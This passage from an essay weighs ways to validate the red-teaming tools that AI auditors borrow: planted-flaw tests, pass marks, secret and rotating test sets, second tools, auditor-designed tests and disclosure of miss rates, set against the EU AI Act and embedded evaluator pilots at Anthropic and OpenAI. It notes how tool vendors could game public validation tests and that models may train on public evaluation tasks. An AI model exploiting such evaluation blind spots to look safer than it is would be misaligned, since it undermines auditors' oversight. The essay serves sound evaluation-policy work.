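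The council later extended the scans to online shops that pass their customers to another company for payment, because breaches were hitting them at what PCI SSC called "alarming rates". The extension is not evidence that the scans work, and the best evidence is discouraging. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built a shopping site with 35 vulnerabilities that they could switch on and off. None of the six payment-card scanners they tried fully followed the council's guidelines, and merchants could get a certificate while major vulnerabilities remained. They also scanned 1,203 real shopping sites with their own tool and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them.

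The study can't show how secure those sites would have been without any scheme, and they may well have been worse. But it does show that a yearly test on planted flaws doesn't guarantee good scans for the rest of the year. A vendor knows which scan is the test, and it has little commercial reason to be strict on the others because merchants are paying in the hope of passing their scans.

NIST's forensic programme avoids that problem by not approving tools. NIST explains that a law enforcement committee chooses which tools to test, and that a toolmaker can ask for a test but can't insist on one. Staff then write a specification with requirements and test cases and post it for comment. NIST's *Computer Forensics Tool Testing Program (CFTT)* says the programme aims to help toolmakers improve their tools and users choose between them. Investigators can read what went wrong in testing, but they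 have no certificate to show a defence lawyer.

According to Becky Lewis of TechBeat Magazine, the programme, which dates from 1999, also gives police agencies free software for testing tools themselves. This is probably the most useful idea for red-teaming. A central body can test only one version of a tool in one setup, while an auditor needs to know how the tool performs with the settings, judge model and target used in the audit. A free kit with flawed assistants, harmless twins and scoring instructions would let a small firm run the planted-flaw test without building it.

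Accreditation applies to the laboratory rather than the tool. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory must validate any method it invents or modifies, and must show that it can carry out a standard method properly before using it. It also compares its results with those of other laboratories where it can, often by testing samples that an organiser sends to all of them. An organiser could similarly send ten audit firms the same flawed assistant. This would test the settings each firm chose and the people who read the transcripts, both of which affect how many flaws a tool finds.

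The standard's note on laboratories' data systems would be a poor model, however. It lets laboratories treat commercial software in general use as sufficiently validated if they use it as its maker intended. That is reasonable for a spreadsheet, but applying it to garak or Petri would excuse auditors from testing the tools that most of them share.

### What AI rules and standards ask now

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal rule about tools. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act set August 2, 2026, as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers that do not comply. It does not specify who decides whether a tool reflects the state of the art.

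The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise evaluations that are sound in themselves, hold outside the test setting and can be reproduced. They also agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe enough or an early search found nobody suitable. The code doesn't require developers to use approved tools or more than one tool, though using a bad scorer would arguably break the promise of soundness.

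Most other official guidance doesn't cover red-teaming. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is a voluntary draft about benchmarks that was open for comment until March 31, 2026. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of AI institutes, excludes even automated red-teaming and doesn't cover how evaluators should build their own tests. ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI from two international standards bodies, has a part on red-teaming, but it was still in development in 2025. Even a finished standard on how to red-team wouldn't necessarily cover how an auditor should check somebody else's software.

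OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, has published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*. It lists good and bad signs in a firm or tool, including for systems in which agents call tools, and tries to help buyers tell real adversarial testing from "jailbreak-only" offerings. Many buyers still struggle to tell them apart, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*. The criteria should help buyers ask better questions, but a vendor can answer them well even if its tool misses half the flaws.

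AVERI, a nonprofit institute started by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking that should hold up even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators work. Neither has legal force. An assurance level describes the whole audit, so auditors can't earn a high level through their choice of tool alone.

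As of late 2026, auditors who use a red-teaming tool they did not build have no general duty to validate it on planted flaws or to use a second tool as well.

### Whether the company lets auditors bring their own tools

Any rule about tools depends on what the company under audit allows. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, gives three uses for outside assessments: confirming a company's results, adding independent methods and supplementing its expertise. An outsider can confirm results by rerunning the company's evaluations, but independent methods usually require software the company didn't choose.

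Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR in October. It asks that evaluators understand how evaluations go wrong, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reported in the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that the six METR researchers get company laptops and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. The access is generous, but an evaluator who used only the internal tools would also miss whatever Anthropic's teams had overlooked.

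OpenAI's terms from November differ among its four assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine the company's alignment evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab may use "some of our own tooling and evaluations" on the models it can reach. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies the devices and pays for the computing. OpenAI must also approve the staff.

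Auditors who bring their own tools may still be barred from publishing what they find. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it used its own tool to find a flaw in one of those models, OpenAI's board-level safety committee would learn of it from the complete report, but the public wouldn't. Transluce will still publish which requests for access OpenAI declined, and will document its conditions using AEF-1.

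The other assessors seem to have somewhat more freedom to choose their methods. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months and can publicly explain the limits of their work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as promising Apollo the tools and computing it needs for independent testing. METR may set its own priorities and design its own experiments within one training run, and Goodfire will use its own platform to look inside models. Mowshowitz thinks the four assessors are good choices but argues that they are getting less than the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September.

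OpenAI says that in its earlier work with outside labs, it let them "apply their own methods". A regulator could give auditors the right to do the same. That right would have to include enough queries, permission to send harmful prompts without losing the account, and freedom to report the results. Otherwise, a rule requiring a mix of tools might leave auditors choosing among the tools the company has installed.

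### What everyone gains and loses from a common tool

The best documented advantage of common tools is that they make comparison possible. Anthropic, for example, could run many companies' models through the same set of Petri scenarios. Sharing maintenance also makes sense, because when one user finds a fault in a harness, everyone can have the fix. But sharing doesn't guarantee funding for that maintenance, and the maintainers of Inspect Evals had to ask for bridge funding.

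Common tools should also help small auditors get started. Fortune reported that AVERI has no plans to become an audit firm and expects accounting firms, testing firms or startups to do the audits. AVERI has raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wants for 14 staff and two years of operations, which gives some idea of what a small organisation in this field costs before it builds a full set of attacks. If each new auditor had to write its own tool, there might be too few auditors, and the EU code allows a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator to go without one.

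The argument against having all auditors use the same tools is that they would share the same blind spots, and developers would have a single target to train against. Experiments on programs, scanners and judges support the first concern, but nobody has traced a real failure to auditors sharing a tool. The evidence for the second concern is also indirect. Models have probably seen many of the public tasks in METR's HCAST during training.

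It matters which misses a rule is meant to prevent. Suppose ten companies build assistants on the same model, all ten assistants have the same flaw, and each company hires one auditor. If the auditors share a tool that misses 30% of flaws, there is a 30% chance that all ten audits miss this one. If they use ten different tools that each miss 30%, three of the ten audits will still miss it on average. The chance that all ten do is far lower. Even if half of all flaws are hard ones that each tool misses half the time, and each tool misses a tenth of the rest, that chance is only about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. (This assumes that nothing except difficulty links the tools' misses.)

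So variety between auditors makes it likely that at least one of them finds the flaw, though it doesn't improve the average audit. Other companies benefit only if the auditor who finds it can tell them, and confidentiality clauses may forbid that. A regulator who wants variety for this reason should therefore also require auditors to report new kinds of flaw to a body that can warn them.

### A validation test with a pass mark

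The simplest rule would let auditors use any tool that passes a public test. Anyone could inspect the test's planted flaws, object to bad ones and repeat the results. Buyers with no expertise could at least avoid the worst tools.

A validation test based on public flaws would also be easy to game. A toolmaker whose product found 14 of the 20 public flaws could write six attacks for the ones it missed and score 20 out of 20. The tool might still be hardly any better at finding flaws in a real assistant.

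Luck is a problem too. Suppose a tool has to find 14 of 20 flaws to pass, and a maker can try three times with fresh flaws each time, much as applicants can under the card scheme:

| Tool's true detection rate | Chance of passing at one attempt | Chance of passing within three |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 16% |
| 60% | 25% | 58% |
| 70% | 61% | 94% |
| 80% | 91% | 99.9% |

A tool that finds only 60% of flaws would probably be certified eventually if it could retake a small test. If the test had 100 planted flaws and a pass mark of 70, the tool would have about a 7% chance of passing within three attempts. A regulator that can't plant 100 flaws shouldn't set a pass mark, and if it does, it should publish a tool's failed attempts along with its pass.

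A pass mark also doesn't show a tool's detection rate or which kinds of flaw it missed. A tool that finds 95% of flaws would get the same certificate as one that finds 71%.

Critics of certificates also expect auditors to check less once a tool is certified. This is plausible, and the practice of the six UK accounting firms hints at it: they mostly retested a tool only when it changed, and relied on the tool's owner to notice the change. But none of the schemes described here has measured whether auditors with approved tools check less than auditors without them. A regulator could test this by giving some audit teams a tool labelled "approved" and others the same tool without the label, then counting the transcripts each team reads.

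A tool's test result also goes out of date. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that evaluators have to keep repeating their tests of AI systems. Tests of the tools have to be repeated too, and a yearly exam like the card industry's would be too infrequent for a tool whose judge changes every few months.

### Keeping the test secret and changing it

It is harder to train a red-teaming tool for flaws that are kept secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes how NIST already applies this idea to models. Its AITE programme tests them on data they can't have seen in advance, starting with models that process both images and text. The same approach should work for red-teaming tools, using assistants with secret flaws instead of hidden data.

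Secrecy also hides badly made flaws, so a testing body could have a second group of specialists review each flaw before using it, then publish the whole set after retiring it. Toolmakers could then dispute their scores, though a year late.

Replacing the flaws also makes scores difficult to compare across years, because one year's set may be harder than the next. If a tool's score falls from 70% to 60%, the tool may have got worse or the new flaws may be harder to find. Running last year's version of the tool on the new set would distinguish these causes, provided the model behind it is still available.

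The tests could also leak in a more ordinary way. If the tool runs on the maker's server, the maker sees every conversation with the flawed assistants and could work out most of the flaws after one round. The testing body would need to run the tool on its own machines or use each set of flaws only once. The second option gets expensive because each round would need 100 new flaws.

### Requiring a second tool

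A rule requiring two tools from different suppliers would be easy to enforce but could achieve very little. In the running example, adding the well-known second tool raised the detection rate only from 70% to 80%.

A rule requiring tools with a "different design" would have to define what counts as different. A tool that runs a fixed list of tests and one that uses an auditor model to improvise them may rely on the same judge to score the results. Even judges from different companies often make the same mistakes. If the rule listed approved differences, toolmakers would supply them whether or not they helped find more flaws.

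It would be better to judge a pair of tools by its results. A body that runs ten tools once each on the same 100 secret flaws can see how much the findings overlap for all 45 possible pairs. An auditor could then look up which tool finds most of what garak misses, instead of guessing from the tools' descriptions. An auditor working alone can't make this comparison well, because six missed flaws are too few to base a choice on.

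There is a fair case against requiring two tools. The extra money might buy a better first tool, more runs of the same tool or a person who knows the field. The comparison of fuzzers and static analysers also supports mixing methods more than mixing brands. A required tool can also hinder an audit. In the bank example from CSET, carrying lockpicks may make the staff suspicious of a tester who is trying to talk their way in. Thousands of standard attacks could likewise get an auditor's account blocked before the more careful testing starts.

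A sensible rule would let auditors either add a second method or narrow their claim. An auditor who has run only one tool, and only in English, could still sign a conclusion limited to that tool's English-language attacks.

### A minimum share of the auditor's own testing

A rule could require auditors to design some of the tests in each audit themselves, instead of naming the tools they must use. This would produce variety without anyone having to define it, because two auditors rarely think of exactly the same attacks. When the ten professionals attacked a university network, most of the vulnerabilities they found were each found by only one or two of them, which gives this some support. Designing tests would also maintain skills that auditors may lose if they only run other people's software.

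A required share of the auditor's own testing is hard to measure. A firm can meet a quota of hours by having a junior employee type variations of a published jailbreak for two days, or a quota of attacks by using a script to rewrite a thousand attacks. An auditor's own tests may also be worse than the borrowed ones. A homemade scorer needs to be checked against a hand-labelled sample just as garak's does, and a rule that required validation only for borrowed tools would give auditors a reason to write poor ones of their own.

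A fixed share would also burden small firms most. UK AISI reports that France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited time and computing power to start by asking which results matter for the decision. An auditor of a bank's assistant who followed that advice might use garak for the well-known jailbreaks and spend all their original testing time on joint accounts and powers of attorney. A rule could require auditors to list the risks that the borrowed tool can't cover, and to test those risks or exclude them from the conclusion. Such a list would be harder to fake than a timesheet, though someone would still have to read it critically.

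### Disclosure alone

The lightest option is to let auditors use any tool, as long as they disclose which one they used, its error rates and the number of planted flaws it missed. This is cheap, doesn't lock auditors into particular methods and gives insurers and large buyers something to compare. A firm with a good detection rate would have a reason to advertise it. Disclosure also suits a field in which nobody yet knows what detection rate a good tool should reach.

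Disclosure works only if the company allows it. METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could share its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know that something is missing, but they still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

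Tool results should be less of a problem. Publishing the number of planted flaws that a scanner missed would not reveal how Anthropic or OpenAI trains its models, so a regulator could reasonably forbid companies to redact it. The toolmaker may object more strongly, since a published miss rate can reduce its sales. The regulator would have to override licence terms that prevent auditors from publishing such rates.

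Some readers may still not know how to use the disclosed results. An insurer may understand what it means that a tool found 14 of 20 flaws, all planted by the toolmaker, but a school choosing a tutoring assistant probably won't. A regulator could begin by requiring disclosure of miss rates on flaws that neither the toolmaker nor the auditor chose, and by publishing results for each pair of common tools. It could add a minimum detection rate for audits that rely entirely on a tool once there are enough results to show what rate separates good tools from those that scored well by luck. A minimum set now would mostly be a guess, and toolmakers would start designing their tools to meet it.
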